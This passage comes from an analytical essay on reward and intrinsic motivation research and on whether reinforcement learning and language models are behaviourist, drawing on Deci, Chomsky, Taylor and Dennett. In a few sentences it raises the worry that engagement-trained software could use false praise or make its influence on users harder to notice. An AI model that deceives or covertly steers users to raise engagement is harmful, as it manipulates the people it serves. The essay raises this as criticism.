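Collins's account also complicates the worry that training could condition users without anyone intending it. If repetition alone strengthens a response, a notification could help to build a habit by getting someone to open the app repeatedly, even when they find nothing worthwhile there. This is only a possibility, because her participants pressed keys for less than a couple of hours. Platforms could investigate it with a version of Adams and Dickinson's test, by looking at users who visited mainly for an account that has since closed. Those who learn of the closure elsewhere and stop coming at once were probably visiting for the account, while habit better explains those who keep opening the app at the usual hour and closing it again.

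## How rewards affect a person's own motivation

Suppose a man writes three book reviews a week for a website because he enjoys it, and the site starts giving him points for each one. If the points work as a reinforcer, he will write more. If the site later withdraws them, a behaviourist would expect him to return to about three a week. Some psychologists expect him to write fewer than three, because the points have changed his sense of why he writes. If they are right, a reward that makes an act more frequent can leave it less frequent than it was originally once the reward stops.

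Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own interest rather than for a separate reward. Behaviourists had long found this hard to explain. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) recalls experiments in which animals endured pain or gave up food for a chance to explore. A behaviourist can always attribute the exploring to some earlier, unnoticed reinforcement, but that reply would fit any behaviour, so it explains very little.

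### Rewards that control and rewards that inform

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory around three needs that they consider universal. Competence is the feeling of being effective and having chances to develop one's abilities. Autonomy is the sense of being the source of one's actions or acting in line with one's values. Relatedness is the feeling of being connected to others, caring about them and being cared about in return. According to the theory, people learn less, persist less and feel worse when these needs go unmet.

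The theory also places motives along a range. One person goes running only because an insurer pays for it, and another goes to avoid feeling guilty. A third dislikes running but values being healthy, and a fourth loves to run. The third runner isn't intrinsically motivated, since running is only a means to health, but has accepted the motive as their own. Psychologists call this internalisation. Internalisation matters for products such as physiotherapy apps, which can't make every exercise fun but might help patients see the point of it.

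In this theory, autonomy is an experience, which psychologists measure by asking people about it. Philosophers usually use the word to mean directing one's life by reasons and values that one accepts as one's own. A person can have one kind of autonomy without the other. A voter deceived by a campaign may feel entirely free, and a nurse who chose the job out of conviction may feel pressured through every night shift. Evidence about the feeling also doesn't refute Skinner's denial of autonomy, because he could say that the environment produces the feeling too.

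In Deci's cognitive evaluation theory, any reward has two aspects. The controlling aspect makes people feel that they are acting for the reward, which lowers their intrinsic motivation. The informational aspect shows them that they are doing well, which raises it. The overall effect depends on which aspect people notice more. A payment for each review will probably feel controlling, whereas a reader's comment that a review was sharp and fair is mostly information. The theory conflicts with the sufficiency claim because it explains a reward's effect by what the person takes the reward to mean.

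### The first experiments

Deci published three small experiments in 1971. In the first, 24 people came to three sessions on different days and worked on Soma puzzles, which involve arranging blocks to match pictures. During a break, the experimenter left the room on a pretext. Participants could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. One group earned $1 for each puzzle they solved, but only in the second session.

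The paid group spent much less time on the puzzles during the break in the last session than in the first. The unpaid group's time also fell, but by less. Ryan and his co-authors favour the theory, but call the sample far too small and the result only marginally significant. When other researchers repeated the experiment, again with 24 students, time on the puzzles fell in both groups and varied greatly between individuals.

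In the second experiment, Deci posed as a supervisor at a college newspaper and timed two four-person teams as they wrote headlines. For three weeks, one team earned 50 cents a headline. After the payments stopped, that team hardly got any faster, while the unpaid team kept improving. Each condition had only one team, so any other difference between the teams could explain the result. The third experiment repeated the first with praise instead of money. Interest held steady among people who received praise and declined among those who didn't.

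Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a similar effect in young children in 1973. They chose the nursery-school children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity, roughly the top half, and promised some of them a "good player award" for drawing. In a free period days after the children drew for the award, they spent significantly less time drawing than children who had received no award. Children who got an unexpected award showed no such drop, which suggests that the drop came from drawing in order to get the award.

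Ryan and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment on helping. When an adult had dropped something or couldn't reach it, toddlers aged about 20 months tried to help nearly 90% of the time. When they helped, the adult gave some of them a cube that worked a musical toy, thanked others, and did not respond to the rest. Later, the toddlers who had earned cubes helped less often than either of the other groups.

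### A dispute over about a hundred experiments

By the 1990s there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement reward and intrinsic motivation*, analysed 96 experiments and found that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall and that praise increased it. The only harm they found was that people who had expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task later spent very slightly less time on it.

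Several critics objected to Cameron and Pierce's meta-analysis. Lepper, Keavney and Drake (1996), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic rewards*, accused them of consistently misusing the method and argued that an average over all kinds of reward was meaningless. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, replied that teachers and textbook writers were already making sweeping claims about rewards in general. One introductory psychology textbook, for example, contained the line "a reward a day makes work out of play". Cameron and Pierce invited their critics to reanalyse the data, and Deci, Koestner and Ryan did so in 1999 with 128 experiments.

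This new analysis found that tangible rewards substantially harm intrinsic motivation. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) explain why the two teams reached such different results. Some of the disagreement was about data. Deci's team said that Cameron and Pierce had missed relevant experiments and made numerical errors, and published a study-by-study list of them. Cameron and Pierce had also discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with about 4% in the new analysis.

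Other disagreements were about which data to include. Deci's team left out boring tasks, arguing that a reward can't destroy an interest that people never had, while Cameron and Pierce had pooled boring and interesting tasks. Pooling can hide a real effect. If rewards lowered motivation by 0.4 on interesting tasks and raised it by 0.2 on boring ones, an equal mix would show a drop of only 0.1. Cameron and Pierce had also included some measurements that researchers took while the reward was still on offer, when people may be working for the reward.

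Researchers also disagreed about how to classify the studies. If an experimenter pays $1 for each solved puzzle, the reward could be for finishing the task or for doing it well. Cameron and Pierce complained that another team had classed seven studies as rewarding good performance when six of them rewarded only doing the task. The classification affects practical advice, because Cameron and Pierce told teachers that they could prevent the harm by rewarding pupils for completing work or reaching a set standard.

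The behaviourists answered the 1999 analysis with two new meta-analyses, one of them on how rewards affect self-determination. *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (Deci, Ryan and Koestner, 1999) objected that this one confused whether a person's actions determine what she gets with whether she feels the actions are her own. A woman who earns a fixed sum for each shirt she sews can control exactly how much she earns, yet feel that she sews only for the money. This part of the dispute was about definitions, so more data would not have resolved it.

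### Effects by type of reward

Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated the exercise with 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The results are given as d, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation within a group. Suppose unrewarded people spend an average of four minutes of a break on a puzzle, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A d of −0.42 then means that people who had been rewarded spend about 50 seconds less on it. The app examples in the table are only illustrations.

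| Type of reward | Example in an app | Later time on the task | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| For doing the task | Points for each daily visit | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| For finishing it | A badge for a completed lesson | −0.48 | No clear effect |
| For doing it well | A medal for a high score | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Unexpected | A surprise gift afterwards | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Not tied to the task | A gift for signing up | No clear effect | No clear effect |
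| Positive feedback | A comment on what went well | +0.33 | +0.26 |

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both find that praise helps, that unexpected rewards do no harm, and that promising a tangible reward just for doing something reduces the time people spend on it later. They disagree about how large and how common the harm is. Lehtivuori's figures count against Cameron and Pierce's advice to reward completion, because completion rewards have the largest clear negative effect in the table. Rewards for good performance remain in dispute, since a 2001 meta-analysis by Cameron and colleagues found that such rewards raised intrinsic motivation or left it unchanged.

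The result also depends on the measure. After rewards for good performance, people spend less time on the task but report slightly more interest in it. Researchers who treat time as the true measure of intrinsic motivation are relying on something like the evidence claim, even though their theory began as a challenge to behaviourism. But people may leave a puzzle alone during the break because they have had enough of it for one day, or continue because they can't bear to have failed.

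Outside the laboratory, the pattern is much weaker. Lehtivuori found no reliable link between performance-based pay and employees' intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.05), and results varied greatly between studies. Where employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative, the correlation was −0.10. These studies are observational, so people who enjoy their work may have ended up in jobs with a particular kind of pay.

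Cerasoli and colleagues examined how well people perform while rewards are on offer in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), which combined 183 samples totalling 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and sport or exercise. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not there were incentives, although less strongly when the incentives depended directly on performance. It predicted the quality of people's performance better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. An app that counts visits or messages measures only quantity, so incentives will tend to look better than they would if it also measured quality.

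### Newer experiments and how long the harm lasts

Most of the experiments behind these averages are small. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests and found that the typical sample was 15 people. Even with 15 people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is about 0.37, nearly as large as the effects in the table. Averaging many studies removes much of this noise, but not if journals mainly publish striking results. Deci's team searched for unpublished studies to guard against this, but Lehtivuori used only published articles.

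Esteves-Sorenson and Broce then ran their own test, which Esteves-Sorenson describes in an interview with Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. Volunteers tasted and rated biscuits in two sessions, without knowing they were in a study. Some learned at the start of the first session that they would earn 75 cents per biscuit. They rated 62% more biscuits than unpaid volunteers and worked 29% faster. When the pay stopped, they still rated slightly more biscuits than the unpaid group, but their ratings seemed to become more careless, perhaps because they resented losing the money. Another group, who knew from the beginning that pay would stop after the first session, also performed no worse than the unpaid group.

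Goswami and Urminsky tracked motivation choice by choice in *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017). People repeatedly chose between a 30-second maths problem and a 30-second video. They made eight choices without pay, then ten in which half the participants could earn 5 cents for each correct answer, then 12 more without pay. In an essay for his business school, Chicago Booth, Urminsky reports results from a series of experiments with nearly 1,100 participants. People who had earned money chose maths much less often than the others on the first choice after the pay ended. The gap narrowed on the second choice and had almost disappeared by the third. Later, the previously paid group chose maths slightly more often than the others.

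Urminsky suspects that participants just wanted a rest. A short, easy break removed the dip. Higher pay also removed it, whereas the theory predicts that higher pay feels more controlling and does more damage. People who had earned money for watching videos showed no dip at all, although watching videos is presumably more fun than maths. These results are serious problems for Deci's account. But if the findings of the earliest experiments are real, tiredness can't easily explain them, because researchers measured interest at least a day after the reward.

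Field studies are more consistent with Goswami and Urminsky. Goswami reviewed 18 studies of temporary incentives for things like going to the gym, losing weight, quitting smoking and staying in education. All of them tracked people for a period after the incentive ended, and none found that they did worse than people who had never had one. In Dallas, the economist Roland Fryer paid seven- and eight-year-olds $2 for each book they read and passed a quiz on. Their reading comprehension improved, and about half of the improvement remained after the payments stopped. That was too little to distinguish from chance, but the children were no worse off than if they had never been paid.

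These findings don't rule out real harm. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues replicated an experiment from Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017). The effect also depends on who takes part. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all of the psychological studies use simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. We can't learn much about apps from these tasks, because few people have as long a history with a Soma puzzle as they have with exercise or a social network.

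Rewards seem to reduce people's own motivation in some laboratory conditions, but there is little sign that temporary rewards usually cause lasting harm in everyday life. However, the field studies mostly concern things that people find difficult or unpleasant, and the theory predicts harm only where people were already interested.

### What a short trial would miss

How long a person's interest stays low after rewards end matters to anyone who designs software around rewards. Suppose the man who writes book reviews goes from three a week to four when the site offers points, and drops to two and a half if it takes them away. A trial that runs only while the points are on offer will show a gain of one review a week. If the site offers points for eight weeks, it gains eight reviews. It then gets half a review a week less than it did before the points, so the gain disappears after 16 weeks if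 his interest doesn't recover. If his interest recovers in two weeks, as the field studies would suggest, the site loses only one of the eight extra reviews.

RL software could make a further mistake if it decided each week whether to offer him points. Once he is used to them, he writes four reviews in a week with points and two and a half in a week without, so the points appear to add one and a half reviews. But he wrote three a week before the points were introduced, so a third of the apparent benefit is only the half a review he has stopped writing without them. The software would count that loss as a reason to keep offering points. To avoid this, the designers would need some users who never receive points and a record of who has received them before. A longer horizon would not be enough without data on people's motivation before the rewards began.

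Many apps never withdraw their rewards, so their figures might not show a drop in users' own motivation. The harm would appear only when a user lost a long streak, changed phones or moved to a service without points. Software that predicts only the next day's response, like the diabetes coach that Yom-Tov's team built, isn't designed to detect such a change.

App features differ in how closely they resemble pay. A notification is usually a cue, not a reward. A like resembles praise, which tends to increase intrinsic motivation, although people can also feel pressure to post things that will attract likes. A streak is closest to a reward for simply doing the task, because a hurried visit counts as much as a careful one. Cognitive evaluation theory therefore predicts that streaks harm intrinsic motivation more than likes or informative comments do. The prediction is plausible, but the laboratory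 studies mostly used money, prizes and praise.

### Trials of points and badges

Gamification is the use of game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards in other activities. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that introduce these elements and then remove them. *The role of rewards in motivation* (Bardach and Murayama, 2025) describes work by Bitter and colleagues, who combined two such studies. Removing pay significantly reduced intrinsic motivation, but removing points and feedback did not. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the studies don't establish that points are safer than money.

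Other results are mixed. Classroom quizzes with points and a team leaderboard increased intrinsic motivation in one study, but points, badges and displays of progress reduced participation in an online course in another. Researchers usually compare a product that has several game elements with one that has none, which can hide the effect of each element. For example, a streak could do harm while a story more than makes up for it. A better trial would randomly assign people to each element separately, withdraw it, and then follow them for weeks.

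Bardach and Murayama think that rewards can help or harm depending on when people receive them. A pupil who has no interest in Roman history may start an educational game for the badges. As she learns more, she notices gaps in her knowledge, begins to see why the subject matters and finds new material easier to follow. Learning then becomes rewarding in itself, and badges may distract from it. This fits the field studies, where incentives often helped people start something they would otherwise have avoided.

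Their account also complicates the contrast with behaviourism, because they argue that curiosity and enjoyment are rewards too, and that the brain handles them in much the same way as food or money. Brain scans give this some support. In a 2010 experiment by Kou Murayama and colleagues, people played a stopwatch game they enjoyed. Areas of the brain associated with reward became more active when they succeeded, whether or not they were playing for money. Once the money stopped, those areas were less active in people who had played for it than in people who had received an unexpected payment.

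If enjoyment counts as a reward, the broad learning claim can be reconciled with all the findings in this literature, because people learn from internal consequences as well as external ones. But the claim is then much less useful for explaining how a company could steer people, because a website can award points but not an interest in books. The control claim depends on consequences that someone else can arrange, and the experiments suggest that these are the most likely to feel controlling.

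### Designing for the three needs

The theory suggests that designers should prefer informative feedback to rewards for mere use, let people choose their own tasks and goals, avoid pressuring language, and reduce rewards once people have become interested. The evidence for this advice is uneven. Ryan and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged four to six ate more vegetables when they could choose which one to eat. The advice about wording has less support. When Deci and colleagues tested whether praise works less well if it sounds controlling, they had only five studies to combine, and Cameron and Pierce cite an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant effect of either kind of praise.

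Some researchers have applied the three needs to AI. Calvo, Peters, Vold and Ryan (2020) argue that designers should consider autonomy at several levels, because a video service can be easy to control on the screen and still take up more of a person's evening than they would like. Kirk and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to long relationships with chatbots, where an assistant might meet someone's need for company while weakening their other relationships. Both papers are conceptual, and neither tests a design on users.

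Ash's developers selected the mental-health chatbot's prompts by whether users returned the next day, and some of the prompts they selected gave users more control over the conversation. This hints that supporting users' autonomy and keeping them engaged may go together more often than critics expect. But the prompts changed in several ways at once, and the developers did not report whether users felt more in charge. A proper test would randomly give some users more choice, then measure how autonomous users felt, the quality of what they did, and whether they kept doing it after the feature ended.

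Such a test would still leave a problem if a company then trained its software on people's answers. Questionnaires about autonomy measure whether people feel they are acting by choice, and software can increase that feeling by making its influence harder to notice. Someone who never realises that an app times its suggestions for moments of boredom may report more freedom than someone irritated by a daily reminder they set themselves, even though only the second person chose when to be interrupted.

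## Reasons, meaning and the charge that reinforcement learning is behaviourist

Deci and Ryan's theory of motivation conflicts with the sufficiency claim, that one can explain behaviour without referring to reasons, beliefs or goals. Linguists and philosophers have also objected to this claim.

Skinner used a hold-up as an example of how threats control behaviour, but two of his best-known critics thought his theory could not explain it. Suppose a man with a gun stops a woman and says, "Your money or your life." Nothing like this has happened to her before, but she hands over her wallet. Most people would say she wanted to live and believed he might shoot.

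### Skinner on private thoughts

Skinner accepted that the woman has thoughts. He called it foolish to deny that people have a private world, and equally foolish to suppose that its privacy makes it different in kind from the world outside. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he counted thinking as behaviour. If the woman silently says "he's going to shoot", she is doing something, just as if she had said it aloud. A psychologist has to explain the silent remark as well as the movement of her hand.

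In Skinner's view, both come from her genes and her past. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, quotes a passage in which Skinner calls what people observe by introspection "collateral products" of those histories. Skinner also accepted that some structure in her body connects her past with what she does now, but left physiologists to describe it. So he could agree that she was thinking about the gun but object to an explanation that stopped at the thought.

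Foxall takes Skinner's version of radical behaviourism as the standard because Skinner coined the term. Other radical behaviourists hold somewhat different views, and Foxall complains that the position is always changing, which makes it hard to criticise.

### Chomsky on stimulus and reinforcement

In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner tried to explain what people say by their present surroundings and their history of reinforcement. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), argued that Skinner's main terms lose their content outside the laboratory. The argument has five steps:

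1. In the laboratory, "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings, because the experimenter decides what counts as the light, the lever press and the food.
2. Anyone who applies these words to speech must either keep those meanings or loosen them.
3. With the strict meanings, the theory covers almost nothing that people say, because nobody has found laws that connect ordinary remarks with features of the surroundings.
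4. With the loose meanings, a psychologist can identify the stimulus or reinforcer only after learning what the person said or wanted. The technical words then just replace everyday ones such as "refers to" and "wants".
5. The theory is therefore either unsupported or no more scientific than the everyday explanations it was supposed to improve on.

Chomsky illustrates the fourth step with a painting. If a visitor looks at it and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the picture controls the remark. But if the visitor had said instead that it was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have to name a different property, so nobody can tell which property is the stimulus until the visitor speaks.

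Chomsky thought the term "reinforcement" had even worse problems. Skinner's examples included writers whose words reach readers centuries later. Since writers can't respond to anything that happens after their death, the reinforcer can only be something they hope for. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of saying that X wants or likes Y. If a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens the act before it, the law of effect is also empty, because it reduces to the claim that things that strengthen acts strengthen them. Chomsky didn't object to that definition in studies of feeding schedules, but he complained that Skinner had no independent way to identify reinforcers in ordinary life.

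On Skinner's account of threats, the woman gives up her wallet because suitable responses have ended threats of injury in the past. Chomsky joked that nobody would respond properly to "Your money or your life" without "a past history of being killed". This is a little unfair, since Skinner's account requires only earlier threats and injuries, and most people experienced some of those at school. But it is still unclear which of those experiences taught her to hand over a wallet.

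In a long reply published in 1970, the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale objected that much of Chomsky's review attacked views Skinner didn't hold, such as the theory that reinforcers work by reducing a drive like hunger. Chomsky had mentioned in passing that Skinner rejected this theory. MacCorquodale accepted that *Verbal Behavior* offered an untested hypothesis, but he thought it reasonable because it relied on processes already demonstrated in the laboratory. He also denied that Skinner's terms were mere paraphrases, since experiments could in principle identify what controls a remark. For example, a researcher could change the painting's colours, subject and frame one at a time and record when visitors stop saying "Dutch".

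MacCorquodale's reply answers the charge that talk of stimulus control must be empty. It gives less support to Skinner's own claims, because Skinner had said that psychologists already understood the basic processes of speech fairly well, and the experiments needed to show this had not been done.

Chomsky also drew on evidence about how children learn to speak. The young child of immigrants may pick up a new language very quickly from other children in the street, while the parents struggle despite constant practice. Children also understand and produce sentences they have never heard. Skinner could call this generalisation from similar stimuli, but Chomsky replied that this only renames the ability without explaining it.

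Later researchers have found some use for Skinner's ideas about language. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (2017) grants that Skinner overstated his case, for instance by extending his analysis to a Shakespeare sonnet, but objects to textbooks that treat the debate as a simple win for Chomsky. According to *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* (2024), *Verbal Behavior* led to relatively little basic research but was fundamental to methods for helping young children with language delays. If those methods work, consequences can help to teach speech, but that wouldn't show that most children learn to speak that way.

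### Explaining an act by its purpose

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor criticised behaviourism in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He argued that we explain an action by its purpose, and that this differs in kind from citing a stimulus that sets off a movement.

The woman's arm might move in the same way if she were passing her wallet to a friend. To describe her as giving in to a robber, we have to mention what she is trying to do. A purposive explanation has the form "she did B because, in her situation, B was required to achieve G". Such an explanation also implies that she would have taken off her watch if the robber had demanded it, and lain down if he had told her to. These movements have little in common except that each seemed necessary for staying alive.

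Behaviourists suspected that purposes were hidden causes which anyone could invent after the event. Taylor replied that an observer can often work out what a goal requires before seeing what the person does, so a purposive explanation can turn out to be wrong. Whether people and animals act for purposes is therefore a question of evidence. Taylor argued that the animal experiments of the time counted against stimulus-response theories. Adams and Dickinson later found that rats press a lever less for food they have come to dislike, which also supports him.

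The argument is effective against explanations of behaviour that leave out goals, but it doesn't establish that the woman has reasons. A guided missile also does whatever reaching its target requires, and few people think it has a reason it could state or reconsider. A model-based RL agent also fits Taylor's formula, since it chooses actions by predicting their consequences.

Taylor also thought that purposive and mechanical explanations compete. On that view, a complete account of the nerves and muscles that moved the woman's hand would rule out her purpose as an explanation, and the case against Skinner would depend on scientists never finding such an account.

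### Explaining and explaining away

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the two kinds of explanation could both be true. Its essay "Skinner Skinned" begins by looking for a good argument behind Skinner's dislike of mental terms. Skinner gave many reasons but contradicted several of them. For example, he complained about explanations that cite things nobody can see, yet accepted that scientists often cite them.

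Dennett finds a better reason in Skinner's complaint about the "inner man", a little person in the head who reads the signals and controls the body. Such a person explains nothing, because we would still have to explain the little person's intelligence. Ordinary mental explanations have a milder version of this problem. "She wanted to live and believed he would shoot" explains why the woman gave up her wallet only if she is rational enough to put the two together. Psychologists are supposed to explain rationality, so they can't take it for granted. Dennett therefore agrees with Skinner that a finished psychology could not rest on beliefs and wants.

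Dennett argues that Skinner was wrong to conclude that beliefs and wants have no place in psychology. Biologists used the idea of a gene for years before they knew what genes were made of, and psychologists can use "belief" in the same way while they look for the mechanism behind it. Finding the mechanism need not show that the belief was an illusion. Engineers can describe every switch in a chess computer to explain how it multiplies numbers and finds good moves, and it is still true that the computer does these things.

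Some explanations do explain intelligence away. The *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. This looks thoughtful, but the routine is much simpler than it seems. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and checks the burrow again, and one wasp did this forty times in a row. Dennett thinks Skinner spent so long finding simple explanations of what pigeons do that he expected every explanation of behaviour to explain intelligence away.

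In Dennett's version of the hold-up, Skinner would be right to treat a robbery victim like the wasp if people gave robbers their wallets only after someone had trained them to, and kept doing so even after the robber had shown that the gun was empty, or when he had policemen on either side. In fact, the victim sensibly hands over her wallet the first time she is robbed, and she would presumably stop if she saw that the gun was empty. Skinner can say that she must have had earlier experiences that were similar in the relevant way, but he has no record of them and can't say what the similarity is. Dennett answers that the relevant experiences are those that taught her certain facts, such as that guns kill people, so Skinner can't say what they have in common without mentioning what she knows.

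A defender could give up Skinner's reasons for avoiding mental terms and still hope that some history of reinforcement will explain the woman's behaviour. Dennett has not proved this impossible, but the defender would need to find that history and show that it predicts what she does when the gun is empty.

The sufficiency claim can therefore mean two things. It may mean that scientists could in principle describe everything that made the woman's hand move without using words like "belief". Dennett accepts this, and it doesn't rule out that she acted for reasons. Or it may mean that her history of reinforcement explains what she did, and that explaining it by her reasons is false or adds nothing. Nobody has shown this for the robbery or for most of what adults do deliberately. It may still be true of some habits, such as when someone keeps opening an app after learning that the only account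 they cared about has closed, which is a little like the wasp's behaviour.

### Is RL a form of behaviourism?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues at DeepMind propose a hypothesis about intelligence in general, including human intelligence. They suggest that abilities such as perception, memory and language can all arise because they help an agent get more reward. For example, a squirrel that needs to keep hunger down has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. On this hypothesis, these abilities don't each need a separate goal.

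Silver and colleagues also treat language as reward-seeking. In their view, people speak to influence others, like a salesperson who learns which words bring the most sales. They acknowledge that this idea goes back to behaviourism and cite *Verbal Behavior*, but they say RL differs from behaviourism because an RL agent can build and use an internal state, meaning information it carries from one moment to the next.

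Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, disagrees. Stimuli, responses and reinforcement in behaviourism correspond to states, actions and reward in RL. Even radical behaviourists accept that an organism has internal states, so internal states can't separate RL from behaviourism. Glukhov calls the reward hypothesis a narrower version of radical behaviourism, and slightly prefers the behaviourist approach to language and social behaviour because it takes a more explicitly evolutionary view of culture.

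Silver and colleagues define an agent by a formula that helps to locate the disagreement:

Aₜ = α(Hₜ)

Hₜ is the agent's history, everything it has observed and done up to time t. Aₜ is its next action, and α is whatever turns the history into the action. Chomsky had described Skinner's problem in almost the same terms, as finding the function that gives a person's response from the history of inputs. He said that nobody could object to stating the problem that way, but he rejected Skinner's belief that the function was simple and that the speaker contributed very little to it.

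Silver and colleagues leave the contents of α open, so the formula alone is not behaviourist. In a robbery simulation, α could be a table of responses that have worked before, or a program that represents the robber, the gun and the exits and plans a way out. Skinner could leave the inner mechanism to physiologists, but RL engineers have to build it, and when they build a planner they need terms for what it predicts and what it is trying to achieve.

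Glukhov is still right that having an internal state doesn't settle whether RL is behaviourist. In 1993 the behaviour analysts John Donahoe, José Burgos and David Palmer developed a theory of reinforcement using simulated neural networks, which have internal states, and saw this as continuing Skinner's programme. John Staddon, who with Simmelhag explained the raccoons' behaviour with their coins, also accepts the name "behaviourist" and has written that the philosophy can be amended while the virtues of the method remain. Behaviour analysts like these can welcome RL as related to their own work without accepting everything Skinner said about explanation.

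Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, call RL behaviourist "in its formal structure". They argue that an RL agent's parameters record which outputs bring reward, but not why. They therefore apply Chomsky's objection to RL, saying that the framework can't distinguish a system that has learned the rules from one that has memorised the right responses.

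This fits a model-free agent fairly well, but not a model-based agent, which records what leads to what. Eponon and colleagues are right that the reward itself can be the same for a system that has learned the rules and one that has memorised the answers. But researchers can tell these systems apart by giving them new problems, as they would with children.

Chomsky's complaint that "reinforcement" is an empty term applies to RL when researchers use rewards to explain what people do. In an RL program, the term isn't empty, because the designers define a numerical reward before the agent learns anything and can discover that it fails to produce the behaviour they wanted. Explaining people's behaviour is different. Glukhov mentions inventors, who typically gain little from their inventions because most of the benefit goes to others. A researcher can add "calling" and "personal fulfilment" to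 the inventors' rewards until inventing looks worthwhile, but has then used the behaviour to choose the reward that is supposed to explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, makes this problem worse.

Silver and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They accept that someone could design a reward to produce any behaviour, but say their hypothesis is stronger, because it predicts that a simple reward, such as one for collecting round pebbles, would produce many abilities nobody had asked for. Researchers could test this on machines, but to test it on people they would have to identify the reward without inferring it from people's behaviour.

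### The algorithm, the builders and the product

Critics who call an AI system behaviourist may be describing its learning algorithm, its builders' view of people, or how the finished product treats its users. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Suppose two banks prepare their cashiers for robberies. At Northern Bank, model-free RL software picks each cashier's next lesson and is rewarded according to the cashier's score on a later test. The lessons explain why handing over the money is usually safest and when it isn't. At Southern Bank, a trainer who uses no software stages mock raids, explains nothing, and pays a bonus to whoever opens the till fastest.

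Northern's algorithm is close to what behaviourists described, but its lessons give cashiers reasons. Southern drills its cashiers much as Skinner trained pigeons, though it uses no algorithm. Its trainer need not hold a behaviourist view of people, since he may think that cashiers normally act for reasons but are too frightened to think during a raid. Staging a raid with an obviously plastic gun could show what each bank has taught. Cashiers who have understood the lessons should notice that the usual advice no longer applies, while those who have only practised the drill may open the till anyway.

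Each claim about an AI system needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is behaviourist | Whether the code only strengthens rewarded actions or also plans with a model |
| The builders hold a behaviourist view of people | How they explain users' behaviour, and whether they think users' reasons matter |
| The product treats users that way | Whether it picks messages purely for their effect, and whether a user's stated reasons change what it does |

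RL's descent from animal experiments matters mostly for the algorithm. Sutton and Barto say in their textbook that they mainly study idealised learning problems rather than directly theorising about how people or animals learn. An engineer can therefore use their methods without holding any view of people.

The answers can also differ in practice. Yom-Tov and colleagues built an exercise coach to serve goals that patients had agreed with their doctors, so in that respect it did not treat them like pigeons in a conditioning experiment. However, the software could use false praise simply to get them walking.

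The three claims are still related. If the reward counts only visits, training will not favour a true message over a false one that brings as many visits, whatever the builders think of their users. Builders who care about users' reasons have to make the reward depend on those reasons, restrict what the software can say, or check the results some other way.

### Language models and Chomsky's argument

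Developers of large language models first train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They then change how the models answer by using rewards based on people's judgements or on automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct. The models learn most of their grammar in the first stage, before the rewards begin.

This supports Chomsky against Skinner on one point. Skinner thought that speakers learn through the effects their words have on listeners, but a model can become fluent without having had a listener. Each correction during training moves the model towards a word that somebody else has already written, which is closer to learning from example than to a rat finding out what a lever does. Calling these corrections "reinforcement" would stretch the term in the way Chomsky complained about.

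The same models are a problem for the view that only a learner with inborn knowledge of grammar could master a language. They are general-purpose learners that start with no built-in rules of English or Chinese and learn both from text. Chomsky made a more cautious claim in 1959, that children's ability to process language "may be largely innate". The models' success doesn't refute this claim or settle how children learn language, because the models learn from vastly more text than any child hears.

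Rewards from human raters also raise Dennett's problem of the inner man, although here the person who understands is outside the machine. A rater prefers one answer about robberies to another because the rater understands both. The algorithm receives only a number, but that number depends on the rater's understanding of what the answers mean. Explaining the chatbot's behaviour by rewards alone therefore leaves out part of what produced it. Automatic checks on sums or computer code don't need a rater each time, although people have to decide what to check.

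Eponon and colleagues think today's models still have the fault that Chomsky found in behaviourist accounts of learning. Anyone who understands "the robber threatened the woman" can also understand "the woman threatened the robber", which philosophers call systematicity. Eponon and colleagues draw on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that neither neural networks nor systems of symbols and rules guarantee it by design. They compare training with human feedback to the patches that ancient astronomers added to their Earth-centred model to make it match what they saw. As evidence, they cite language models that could solve competition problems but failed when they had to chain two primary-school sums.

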